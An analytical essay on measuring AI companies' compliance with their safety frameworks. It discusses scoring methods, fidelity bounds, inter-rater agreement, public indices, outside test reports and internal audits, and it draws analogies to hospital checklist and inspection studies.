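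The trigger for external review became difficult to score in November 2026. Under the policy, a model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In documentation dated the day before, Anthropic had concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the filing concerns the company's research as a whole and the documentation concerns a single model.

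The confusion comes from the policy's wording. The policy uses the threshold to classify models, but one way to meet it is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which is not a property of any one model. On a literal reading, the filing does not trigger an external review. On a looser reading, the next Risk Report will satisfy half of the trigger, and whether it satisfies the other half will depend on how much is redacted. Researchers should choose a reading now, before they know which one would favor Anthropic.

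A company can also do something that no trigger requires. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research when Anthropic had not classed any model as highly capable, so the item requiring external review did not apply. The review should be recorded as voluntary practice but not scored under that item. Even if the item had applied, this review alone would not have met it, because a full review must cover every section. The Trust can also request an external review, but thezvi reports that it had not done so for the August report, so that item also remains untriggered.

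Some promises give a company two ways to comply. Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards as a Risk Report describes them or to report the change. In August it disclosed that contractors had held 133 million conversations with models whose filters against biological weapons were off. It admitted that the February report had not considered the platforms involved, and it raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". The disclosure may satisfy the promise to report changes. But the February report appears not to meet a separate item, which requires each report to document the safeguards in place, if version 3.0 of the framework, which governed that report, included this requirement. The same event can therefore count for a company on one item and against it on another.

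A single word can change what an item requires. Anthropic promises to ask external reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, so it complies by asking, even if the comments take 60 days.

The policy also refers to a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public goals and not hard commitments. Some of these goals are still easier to check than the commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its filters that would match everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 and specified the comparison that would determine whether it had met the goal. By its own account, it completed the goal on 6 October 2026, and it announced this on 19 October. The item has an action, a date and a test fixed in advance,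 but Anthropic wrote the goal, chose the test and announced the result. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomes the roadmap and the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### Grading the text, testing controls or rating maturity

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) compares three ways for an outside reviewer to measure compliance. The one that takes the least work is to grade each commitment as written, either pass/fail or on a scale such as compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant. Readers can match every grade to a sentence in the framework, but where that sentence is unclear, the grade depends on how the reviewer interprets it.

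Another option is a control framework. A control is a policy, process or technical measure that changes a risk. The company or a firm it hires states the objective behind each commitment and lists controls that should achieve it, and the reviewer then tests a random selection. In one example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after the company deploys a model. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.) They suggest five controls, each of which the reviewer marks yes or no:

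- Two team members have the job of monitoring the safety case.
- The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents.
- Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback.
- Staff review the threat model every quarter.
- The team holds a meeting about the safety case after each release.

These are much easier to check than "the safety case remains accurate", but they are only indirect evidence of it. All five could be in place while the safety case omits an attack method that appeared last month. To guard against this, a reviewer can test the objective directly by picking a known change since the release and checking how long the team took to revise the argument. Letting the company choose its own controls adds another risk, since it could list only what it already does.

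The remaining option is to rate the maturity of the company's processes, from improvised to excellent. Homewood and colleagues illustrate it with a commitment to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds. At level 1 the company does little or no forecasting. At level 2 it has described a process and repeats it, for instance every quarter, and managers make some use of the results. At level 3 the process is fully described, staff follow it consistently, and managers use it fully in their decisions on preparedness. At level 4 the company brings in outside feedback, measures its accuracy and updates its forecasts as news arrives. At level 5 its forecasts are as good as those of the best human forecasters, and a reviewer can recalculate its accuracy figures. A company complies if it reaches a target level, often 3.

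The same company can pass or fail depending on the assessment method. Suppose a company has promised only to forecast when its models will reach each threshold. It issues a forecast after every release, but managers rarely use it. The company complies with the text of its promise. Under a control framework, it would pass a control requiring a forecast after each release and fail one requiring managers to discuss it. On a maturity scale, it is at level 2, below a target of 3.

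The best way to measure fidelity is with a control framework in which every control traces back to a sentence the company wrote. The maturity scale adds demands that the company never accepted, such as fully using forecasts in decisions, and is better suited to helping a willing company improve. Homewood and colleagues warn that using it to test compliance is expensive and uncommon. They suggest three packages, none of which uses a maturity rating. The minimal one grades the text directly, and the two more demanding ones use controls.

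### Calculating the score

Suppose a reviewer has drawn up 20 items for one company. Four never applied because nothing triggered them. For the other 16, the evidence shows nine met and two unmet, and leaves five unknown. Fidelity then has a lower and an upper limit:

- Lowest = met ÷ (met + unmet + unknown) = 9/16, or 56 per cent.
- Highest = (met + unknown) ÷ (met + unmet + unknown) = 14/16, or 88 per cent.

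The gap of 31 percentage points reflects what the reviewer doesn't know, and better access to the company would narrow it. Reviewers who want a single figure have to make an assumption, and different assumptions can produce quite different scores from the same facts.

| Treatment of the items | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown items count as unmet | 9/16 | 56% |
| Untriggered items count as met, unknown items as unmet | 13/20 | 65% |
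| Unknown items drop out | 9/11 | 82% |
| Unknown items count as met | 14/16 | 88% |

An evaluator who drops the unknown items assumes that they would turn out like the known ones. That assumption is probably too generous, because companies choose what to publish and have little reason to disclose their failures.

Counting untriggered items as met is a worse mistake. It raises the lower limit from 56 to 65 per cent without the company doing anything more. If 16 of the 20 items were untriggered, two met and two unmet, the company would score 90 per cent despite keeping only half of the promises that applied. This error is especially likely with frameworks because many of their promises concern dangers that have not yet arrived. A reviewer also needs evidence that the trigger did not occur. If this is uncertain for one of the four items treated as untriggered, the limits become 9/17 and 15/17,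 or 53 and 88 per cent.

Splitting an item also changes the score. If a reviewer divides one of the nine met items into three, the lower limit rises from 9/16 (56 per cent) to 11/18 (61 per cent). To prevent this, the reviewer can give each commitment one point and divide it among its items. Core items should have their own score. If six of the 16 items are core, and two of those are met, two unmet and two unknown, core fidelity lies between 33 and 67 per cent, compared with at least 70 per cent for the other ten items.

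When steps form a chain, the average completion rate per step can overstate how often a company completes the whole chain. Suppose a company must test a model, report the result, decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, install safeguards and confirm that they work. If it does each step 90 per cent of the time, its average is 90 per cent. But if lapses at different steps are independent, it completes all five only about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). That figure would be 90 per cent if the lapses always fell on the same models, and 50 per cent if no two lapses fell on the same model. All-or-none scoring measures this figure directly because it gives credit only when every step is completed.

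The Australian training sessions averaged 89 per cent, but their all-or-none score would be only 12.5 per cent, the share of sessions that earned all 15 points. That score would be too harsh, because most of the lost points were for referring to the guideline too seldom or running outside the planned length, neither of which necessarily spoils a session. All-or-none scoring would be fair for a chain of AI safeguards, because a test that finds a danger doesn't protect anyone if the result never reaches the person deciding on release. An average is better for separate duties, such as publishing a report and protecting whistleblowers.

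### When the wording leaves nothing to check

A company that writes "we may consider pausing development" complies whether it pauses, carries on, or never discusses the matter, so no evidence could show the clause was unmet. Counting it as met would give the company a point for a clause it could not break. Reviewers should leave such clauses out of the fidelity score and report separately how many the framework contains.

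Other phrases can be partly checked. Anthropic "will usually" seek feedback on its Risk Reports from trusted outsiders, which a reviewer could test over ten reports but hardly over two. It "will aim to" minimise redactions, so a reviewer would need evidence of effort, not just a count of redactions. A firm promise can also depend on a vague condition. Anthropic says it will discuss "noteworthy" changes to its safeguards, but it decides which changes are noteworthy.

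Vague promises also distort comparisons between companies. Suppose one company makes 20 exact promises and keeps 16, while another makes five exact promises and 15 optional ones and keeps all five exact ones. If only exact promises are scored, the first company's fidelity is 80 per cent and the second's is 100 per cent, even though the first kept more than three times as many exact promises. A fidelity score should therefore be reported with a measure of how much of the framework's text is exact.

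The most detailed checklist available comes from the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Each framework received a mark from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, with "we may" earning less than "we will". Two researchers divided the areas between them and gave the first marks, and two others reviewed all 780 marks.

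Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent, and Anthropic highest, at 34, followed by OpenAI at 33. A framework that combined the best treatment of each criterion among the twelve would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best was 75 per cent and the median 20. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that companies could do much better by copying one another. But they acknowledge that companies outside the five leading developers, which received 16 of the 65 best marks, may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

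These scores measure neither fidelity nor adequacy. Stelling and colleagues looked only at the frameworks, so the scores reflect how thorough a company's document is, regardless of how careful the company is in practice. They checked whether a process was present, not whether it was any good, so a company could earn high marks for a clearly defined threshold that is set too high to catch anything. They also chose an aspirational benchmark, so Anthropic's score of 34 per cent does not mean that it does a third of what is necessary. That score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten. The study discloses that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 per cent.

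Small differences in the ranking mean little. Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, but raising the mark on one of the 65 criteria from 25 to 50 per cent adds about 0.4 points to the total on average, so a few borderline judgements could reverse their order. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers a broader range of company conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta only 5.

Companies could easily make many of their promises checkable. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments. As an example of an optional clause, they cite an earlier Anthropic policy, which said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on capabilities and safeguards. A checkable version might require the Responsible Scaling Officer to consult two outside biologists before release if a model scores within ten points of the threshold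 on a biological weapons test. This version specifies a trigger, an actor, an action and a deadline, and two dated letters would show whether the company had complied.

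## Scoring companies from public evidence

Once a researcher has a list of items, the easiest way to score companies on them is to read what the companies publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to score the promises that AI companies first made to the White House in 2023. Sixteen companies had signed by July 2024, when Apple joined. Those promises are looser than a safety framework, but scoring frameworks from public documents raises the same difficulties.

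Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each a verbatim excerpt from the White House text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four items: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. For each of the 480 company-item pairs, they searched the company's own reports, blog posts, policies and technical documentation up to 31 December 2024, using an AI search tool to supplement their reading. They ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. A company scored one point on an item if its documents showed it had done what the item described, and zero otherwise.

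OpenAI came top with 25 points out of 30 (83 per cent) and Apple came last with four (13 per cent). Early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, tended to score higher.

| Commitment | Points awarded | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of audio and images | 59 of 64 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 72 of 112 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 35 of 64 | 55% |
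| Information sharing | 34 of 64 | 53% |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 11 of 48 | 23% |
| **All items** | **256 of 480** | **53%** |

The overall average is 54 per cent in the published paper's abstract and 52 per cent in the abstract on the conference's web page. The item scores give 53.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues published all of these scores, so readers can check the average and try other weights. Public reporting has seven items and rewards for reporting flaws have only two, so when every item counts equally, a company gains more by publishing a lot than by paying people to find its mistakes. Google leads Microsoft by 77 per cent to 73 under that weighting, but Microsoft leads by 74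 to 72 when every commitment counts equally.

### What a zero means

A zero in this study means that the search found no document good enough to earn the point. But the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, so they could have kept the other seven without publishing any evidence of it.

This matters most for the security of model weights, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief. Anthropic lost the point for limiting access to weights because its policy described tools for managing access without saying that they covered the weights. Nvidia sells services for detecting insider threats, but lost the point for detecting them because it did not clearly state that it uses those services itself. Neither result shows that the company was careless. In fidelity-score terms, nearly all of these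 zeros are unknown items that the scorers counted as unmet.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may be keeping promises without disclosing it. They argue that disclosure is still a fair standard for such prominent pledges, and that because each point on weight security was earned by at least one company, the others could probably say more without endangering anything. This is a good argument for asking companies to disclose more, but a disclosure score still doesn't measure security.

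Documents can also make a company look better than it is. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents anyone from detecting some child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even where a company also did something that worked against the same goal.

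Silence is much stronger evidence of a breach when the company has promised to report publicly. Only five of the sixteen companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations, which is probably the most damaging result in the study. A researcher should still check that the commitment applied before recording a breach. The version that companies signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a signatory that never built one didn't have to report. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model whichever version applied.

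### Points for promises that did not apply

Half of the companies made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to watermark. Wang and colleagues gave each of them all four watermarking points by default. The average score for this commitment is 92 per cent with those companies included and about 84 per cent among the eight that made such models. Watermarking is the highest-scoring commitment either way, but the default points raise some companies' scores substantially.

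Palantir is the extreme case. It received the four watermarking points and also all three for the security of model weights, on the grounds that it was not a frontier developer. Those seven points are half of its total of 14. Without the items that did not apply, Palantir has seven points out of 23, and its score falls from 47 to 30 per cent.

The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results section of the published version, and Palantir's three default points account for the difference. The final item scores add up to 11 points out of 48, or 22.9 per cent. Without Palantir's points the total would be eight out of 48, or 17 per cent, so the abstract evidently kept a figure from before Palantir received them. The paper also still reports that eleven companies scored zero on this commitment and that none got full marks, but in the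 final scores ten got zero and Palantir got full marks. The companies that had weights to protect earned eight points out of 45, or 18 per cent, so neither average describes them quite accurately.

Across the whole study, companies received 35 points for commitments that did not apply to them at all. Removing those items lowers the overall average only slightly, from 53 per cent to just under 50. Points awarded by default matter more for safety frameworks, where many items have not yet been triggered.

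### How often two scorers agree

Two of the four team members scored all 480 pairs independently and agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent. All four then discussed the remaining 117 and settled on a score for each. Some of the initial agreement, which Wang and colleagues describe as substantial, would have happened by chance.

If the two scorers had ignored the evidence and each awarded points at random 53.3 per cent of the time, both would have awarded the point on 28.4 per cent of items (0.533 × 0.533) and both would have withheld it on 21.8 per cent (0.467 × 0.467). They would have agreed on about half of the items, or 241 of the 480.

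Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It is the agreement achieved beyond chance, as a share of the agreement that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502), or about 0.51. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On the most commonly used scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate", and "substantial" begins above 0.60.

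The kappa of 0.51 is an estimate. It assumes that each scorer awarded points at the same rate as the final scores, because Wang and colleagues did not report the two scorers' separate rates. If both had awarded more points in the first round, say 70 per cent, chance agreement would be higher and kappa would be 0.42.

With 117 disputed pairs, the average company had about seven disputed items, worth 24 percentage points of its score. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is much larger than disputes on that scale could explain. The order at the top is less certain, because OpenAI has 25 points, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22, and deciding one item differently could produce a tie.

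Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments, and they wrote more specific criteria as disputes came up. That probably made the final scores better than the first ones, but two new people would have to score the same documents with the finished criteria to show how reproducible the scores are. Reporting agreement for each item would also help, since scorers are likely to disagree far more about "protect children" than about "report capabilities", a point that every company earned.

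Even a kappa of 1 would show only that scorers read the documents the same way. If a company exaggerates in its documents, careful scorers will agree on a score that is too high.

### Letting experts choose the weights

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades companies by expert judgement rather than by adding up points. Institute staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, and seven specialists in machine learning and governance give each company letter grades by domain. The reviewers get no fixed weights for the indicators, and not all of them grade every domain. The Institute averages their grades within each domain and then averages the domains. The fourth edition, from summer 2026, covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June. On 2 December, the Institute listed no later edition.

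| Company | Framework published by June 2026 | Replied to the survey | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Yes | No | D | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | D− | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba | No | No | D− | D− (0.87) |
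| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | No | No | F | F (0.33) |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences. OpenAI missed the 2.3 needed for a C+ by 0.02, and the Institute calls OpenAI's grade a C+ elsewhere in the same document.

An expert can see when one missing safeguard makes ten others useless, which a simple count of points can't show. But readers don't know what went into the expert's grade. If a company deserves an A in three of a framework's four areas and an F in governance, a reviewer who weights the areas equally would give it a B, while one who gives governance half the weight would give it a C. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can calculate how far the reviewers agreed. An average of C might come from four reviewers who all chose C, or from two who chose A and two who chose F.

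The grade for safety frameworks also combines answers to several questions. Its four indicators match the four areas in SaferAI's study and concern the content of a company's published framework. But Z.ai and Alibaba, which had no framework, got a D−, only one step below xAI, which had one. Reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams and signing safety commitments. Reviewers also criticised the leading companies for retreating from pledges to pause, which is a judgement about changes between versions of a framework. Readers therefore can't infer adoption, fidelity or adequacy from the grade.

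The Future of Life Institute handles missing disclosures differently from Wang and colleagues. It leaves out spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. This avoids marking down a company that has good security but doesn't disclose it, though it also avoids marking down a company with bad security. If the item matters, it is better to list it and mark it "unknown".

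### Asking the companies

The Institute also sends companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record. Five of the nine replied in 2026. Companies that don't reply can score lower, both because reviewers have less evidence about them and because taking part in the survey is one of the indicators for information sharing.

The 2025 survey shows how little we can learn from a general self-rating. Based on the companies' own answers, the Future of Life Institute recorded Anthropic's and xAI's frameworks as "substantially implemented", meaning that most of the policies, processes and safeguards in them were fully operational. It listed OpenAI's and Z.ai's as in progress and could not determine how far Google DeepMind and Meta had got.

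On this evidence xAI was ahead of OpenAI, but the reviewers who graded the two companies in summer 2026 gave OpenAI's framework a C+ and xAI's a D. They found that xAI had no defined decision-making authority and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. xAI may have truthfully reported high fidelity to an inadequate framework, or it may have rated itself too generously. We cannot tell which from the survey.

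Companies' accounts of their own compliance are generous in cases where someone can check them. Wang and colleagues compared several companies' accounts of how they had met the White House commitments with the supporting documents. Salesforce credited itself with rewarding outsiders who find flaws, but had not said that its reward programme covered AI systems. Meta counted its public releases about its models as information sharing, but Wang and colleagues required something beyond public disclosure. The disagreement over Meta is about what the commitment meant, and a company will naturally prefer an interpretation under which it has already complied.

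A company may also be sincerely mistaken. If a survey had asked Anthropic in February 2026 whether its biological weapons filters were in place, an honest employee who had overlooked the contractor platforms might well have said yes.

Companies give better answers when asked about particular events than when asked to rate themselves. It is harder to give a flattering answer to "When did outside testers finish work on your latest model, and when did employees start using it?" than to "How fully have you implemented external testing?" In 2026 the Institute took a step toward more specific questions by asking companies about their financial and governance ties to each outside evaluator.

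Answers that embarrass a company deserve more trust, since it has little reason to invent them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use. The Institute then gave advice about internal use to OpenAI but not to the companies that had said nothing about it. The criticism of OpenAI was fair, but if only candid companies are criticised, next year's answers will be less candid. An index can prevent this by recording the silent companies as "unknown" on the same item, in the same table.

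### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI's study of framework texts scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch scored Google DeepMind far higher than Meta. Google also scored higher than Meta in the other two sources, by 23 points to 20 in Wang and colleagues' study and by 2.01 to 1.32 in the *AI Safety Index*.

Most of the conflict arises because the assessments scored different things. SaferAI scored only the frameworks. The *AI Safety Index* also rates the two companies' frameworks similarly, giving Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, the narrowest gap between them in any of its six domains. It puts Google DeepMind more than a full grade ahead on information sharing and on current harms, where reviewers marked Meta down for its record on children's safety. AI Lab Watch also covers conduct beyond the frameworks. So the two companies' frameworks were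 of similar quality, and most of Google DeepMind's lead comes from other things.

The sources also differ in whom they scored. Wang and colleagues assessed Google as a whole, and its lead over Meta consists of three items: limiting access to model weights, reporting on societal risks, and empowering trust and safety teams. Meta was then letting anyone download the weights of its leading models, so the item on access could apply to Meta only before release. Both companies have revised their frameworks since SaferAI's study, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so a one-point gap from 2025 is not evidence about the current texts.

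Agreement between indices may not confirm either one, because indices with few companies in common can agree by chance. Wang and colleagues and the *AI Safety Index* share four companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one. Both put OpenAI and Anthropic in the top two places, then Google, then Meta. A random ordering of the four would put Google third and Meta fourth one time in twelve.

The indices are not independent either. For its assessment of frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading. It also used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research. Wang and colleagues worked separately but also relied on what companies choose to publish. A company could therefore score higher on every index by improving its documentation and changing nothing else.

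If several teams with different weights and different reviewers reach the same ranking, it probably isn't the result of one team's preferences. So Anthropic and OpenAI do seem to publish more about safety than Mistral does. To learn whether they also behave more safely, we need evidence that the companies didn't write.

### Testing a company from outside

A researcher can test a company's promises about how it treats the public by acting as an ordinary member of the public. Most of the big developers had promised the White House or the British government that they would accept outsiders' reports of flaws, including ordinary security holes and problems with how their models behave. In early 2024 a researcher looked for each company's reporting procedure, sent in test reports, and scored each company out of 20.

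Google and Nvidia got full marks, and Stability AI got one point. A company could have scored 17 points, enough for a place in the top five, by listing an email address and answering the messages. By contrast, the researcher found an address for every company's press office within minutes. These results are dated, since companies have had almost three years to improve, but the method is still as good as it was.

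The results can also be used to check scores based on documents, because Wang and colleagues had two items on rewards for reporting flaws. Fifteen companies appear in both exercises. The seven that earned neither of Wang and colleagues' points averaged 8 out of 20 in the 2024 test, the five that earned one averaged 12.4, and the three that earned both averaged 14.3. Documents were therefore some guide to how companies handled reports, but they could be badly wrong about a single company. Nvidia earned neither point but had a perfect score for its reporting channel, while OpenAI earned both and scored 12. Part of the mismatch arises because the exercises were ten months apart and because a company can handle reports well without paying rewards.

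Medical researchers use the same idea to study doctors. They train an actor to describe the same symptoms at many clinics while posing as an ordinary patient. After each visit, the actor fills in a checklist of what the doctor asked, examined and prescribed. Every doctor faces the same case, so differences in treatment can't come from differences in patients, and doctors don't change their behavior for an observer. The findings also don't depend on the doctors' notes, which may omit things they did or include things they didn't do. Researchers commonly ask doctors to agree in advance to a visit at an unspecified time, which addresses the most serious part of the deception without revealing who the actor is.

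A study of AI companies could copy most of this design. The researcher would set the scoring rules in advance, write one report of a real but minor flaw, adapt it to each company's model, and send it from an ordinary account. A real flaw is better than an invented one because it gives safety staff something useful to work on. The researcher might score whether the company acknowledged the report within a week, whether someone with relevant knowledge replied, and whether the company had fixed the flaw three months later.

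One report per company is too few to compare reply rates. Suppose every company answers 80 per cent of the reports it receives. If a researcher sends one report to each of sixteen companies, about three will not answer and will look worse than the rest, even though they are no different. Sending ten reports to each would be much more informative, but still imprecise. A company that answered all ten could have a true reply rate as low as 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

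Outsiders can test watermarks in a similar way. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon points partly for stating that every image and video from its Nova models carries a watermark, and for pointing to a tool that detects it. A researcher could generate a few hundred images and run them through the tool, then crop and compress them and try again. Outsiders can also test whether a model refuses requests its developer says it will refuse, although this carries more risk for the tester. Wang and colleagues cite research by Longpre and colleagues, who found that unclear company policies can discourage outside testers by making them fear legal action. Researchers running such tests should first get written permission, on terms that don't reveal when the test will happen or which account will run it.

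Outsiders can use test cases to check only a narrow range of a company's practices. Medicine has the same limit, since an actor posing as a patient can fake a headache but not a broken leg. An outsider can find out whether a reporting channel works, but cannot send a test case to the committee that decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, or see who can copy the model's weights. A company that knows about such tests may also maintain its public channels better than the parts of its framework that only employees can see.

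## Checking practice from inside the company

Outsiders need access to a company to check practices that only its employees can see. In a compliance review, the company gives an independent reviewer that access to examine whether the company follows its own framework. The review's value depends on what the reviewer can see, whether staff know the reviewer is coming, and who chooses and pays the reviewer.

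### Four tiers of evidence

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence a reviewer could use into four tiers. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts, Board minutes and signed statements from managers, concerns how the company means to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as process documents and approval emails, concerns how the company turns those intentions into routines. Operational evidence concerns what staff do day to day, and the reviewer gathers it by interviewing them, sitting in on meetings, or following one piece of work from start to finish. Technical evidence comes from the models and the systems around them, and includes test results, logs and the reviewer's own tests.

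Suppose a company promises that its filters against biological weapons will stay on wherever outsiders can use its models. Each tier helps answer a different part of the question.

| Tier | What the reviewer looks at | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation chart, Board minutes | Somebody is responsible for the filters, and the Board has discussed them | Whether anyone switched them on |
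| Procedural | Written rules for exemptions, approval tickets | Staff followed the rules in the cases on file | Exemptions that nobody filed |
| Operational | Interviews with engineers, a walkthrough of one new platform | Engineers know the rule and follow it while the reviewer watches | Platforms they have forgotten or would rather not mention |
| Technical | Filter logs, the reviewer's own test requests | The filter was on at the times and places in the logs | Platforms that have no logs, and why somebody switched a filter off |

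A reviewer could work through all four tiers and still miss a lapse like the one Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The filters were off on contractor platforms that the company's February report had not considered, so a reviewer who started from the platforms in that report would have missed them. Reviewers can avoid this problem by starting from a list compiled for another purpose, such as billing records for every account that sends requests to the models.

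The deeper tiers take more resources and carry more security risk. Senior staff can supply structural evidence in a few documents, at little risk to security, but Homewood and colleagues warn that it gives only limited assurance that the company is complying. Technical evidence gives the most assurance, but it takes specialist skills and a lot of computing power, and it exposes the company to leaks and theft. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020.

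Documents are of little use without people to explain them. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. But employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or own shares and would lose money if a release slips. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys and private interviews. Even with these protections, interviews are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for proving what happened.

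### Recorded and observed compliance

Much of the evidence in the middle tiers is staff records of their own work. Hospitals have tested how reliable such records are, because an observer can watch an operation and compare it with the completed form.

Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, observed 142 operations on children and noted which of 13 checks the team made before the first incision. According to the hospital's own data, the teams had complied in every case, but the observers saw no team complete all 13 checks, and the average was four. If one tick covers all 13 checks, a nurse who saw the team pause and confirm the patient's name may honestly tick the box.

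Teams skip some steps much more often than others. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist in UK operating theatres* (Pickering, Robertson and colleagues, 2013) covers 294 operations at five hospitals. Teams attempted the check before the incision in 87 per cent of operations, but the check at the end in only 9 per cent. When they attempted the earlier check, they shared all the required information only 55 per cent of the time. The likely equivalent at an AI company is work due after a release, such as revising a safety case, when the team has moved on to the next model.

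A reviewer can therefore use a file of completed forms as a starting point for measuring fidelity, but not as the measure itself. Suppose a company's records show that staff completed a safety step for 190 of 200 changes to its models, or 95 per cent. The reviewer picks 40 of the 190 at random, checks each against independent evidence, and can confirm only 30. The best estimate is then that staff completed the step for three quarters of the 190, or about 143 changes, which is 71 per cent of all 200. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 57 to 82 per cent, but even 82 per cent is well below the recorded 95.

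If a reviewer traces 30 records and finds no errors, as many as one in ten of all the records could still be false, at 95 per cent confidence. That error rate may be tolerable for minor paperwork but not for decisions to release a model, so the reviewer should trace every release decision.

### Behaviour under observation

Watching people work avoids the problem of false records, but people behave differently when watched. Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, measured this in two hospital units over eight months. An electronic system counted every use of the soap and hand-rub dispensers and tracked the hospital's hand hygiene auditors. Staff used a dispenser about three times as often when an auditor could see it, and the increase came after the auditor arrived. Auditors counting only what they saw would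 have greatly overestimated normal practice.

The same thing happens across whole hospitals. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, studied 1,984 hospitals that had a surprise inspection between 2008 and 2012, comparing Medicare patients admitted during the inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it. Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, against 7.21 per cent in the other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. It was larger at major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent. It is unclear what staff did differently, since other measures of patient safety did not change significantly.

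Unannounced inspections like these stop people preparing, but people can still change their behaviour once the inspectors are in the building. The two studies also suggest that inspections most distort the measures that people can change immediately. Hand-washing tripled, while mortality, which depends on hundreds of actions by many people, fell by less than 2 per cent of its usual level. A reviewer at an AI company should expect the same pattern. Staff can answer tickets promptly and attend safety meetings while the reviewer is around, but they can't go back and run a test they skipped months earlier.

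A short review can overstate how often staff complete a step if they are more careful while it is under way. Suppose they complete the step 90 per cent of the time during a one-week review each quarter, and 60 per cent of the time in the other twelve weeks. The reviewer would see 90 per cent, but the average for the quarter would be about 62. For a more accurate figure, the reviewer can sample events that ended before anyone knew the review was coming, and should publish the date the company received notice.

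That advice sends the reviewer back to old records, which may be false. The hand hygiene study avoided this dilemma because its dispensers recorded each use automatically, whether or not an auditor was there. AI companies have plenty of similar records. If a company promises to test each model before its employees start using it, a reviewer can compare the time stamp on the last test with the one on the first request from an employee. Somebody could tamper with the logs, but it is much harder to falsify a log by accident than to tick a box wrongly.

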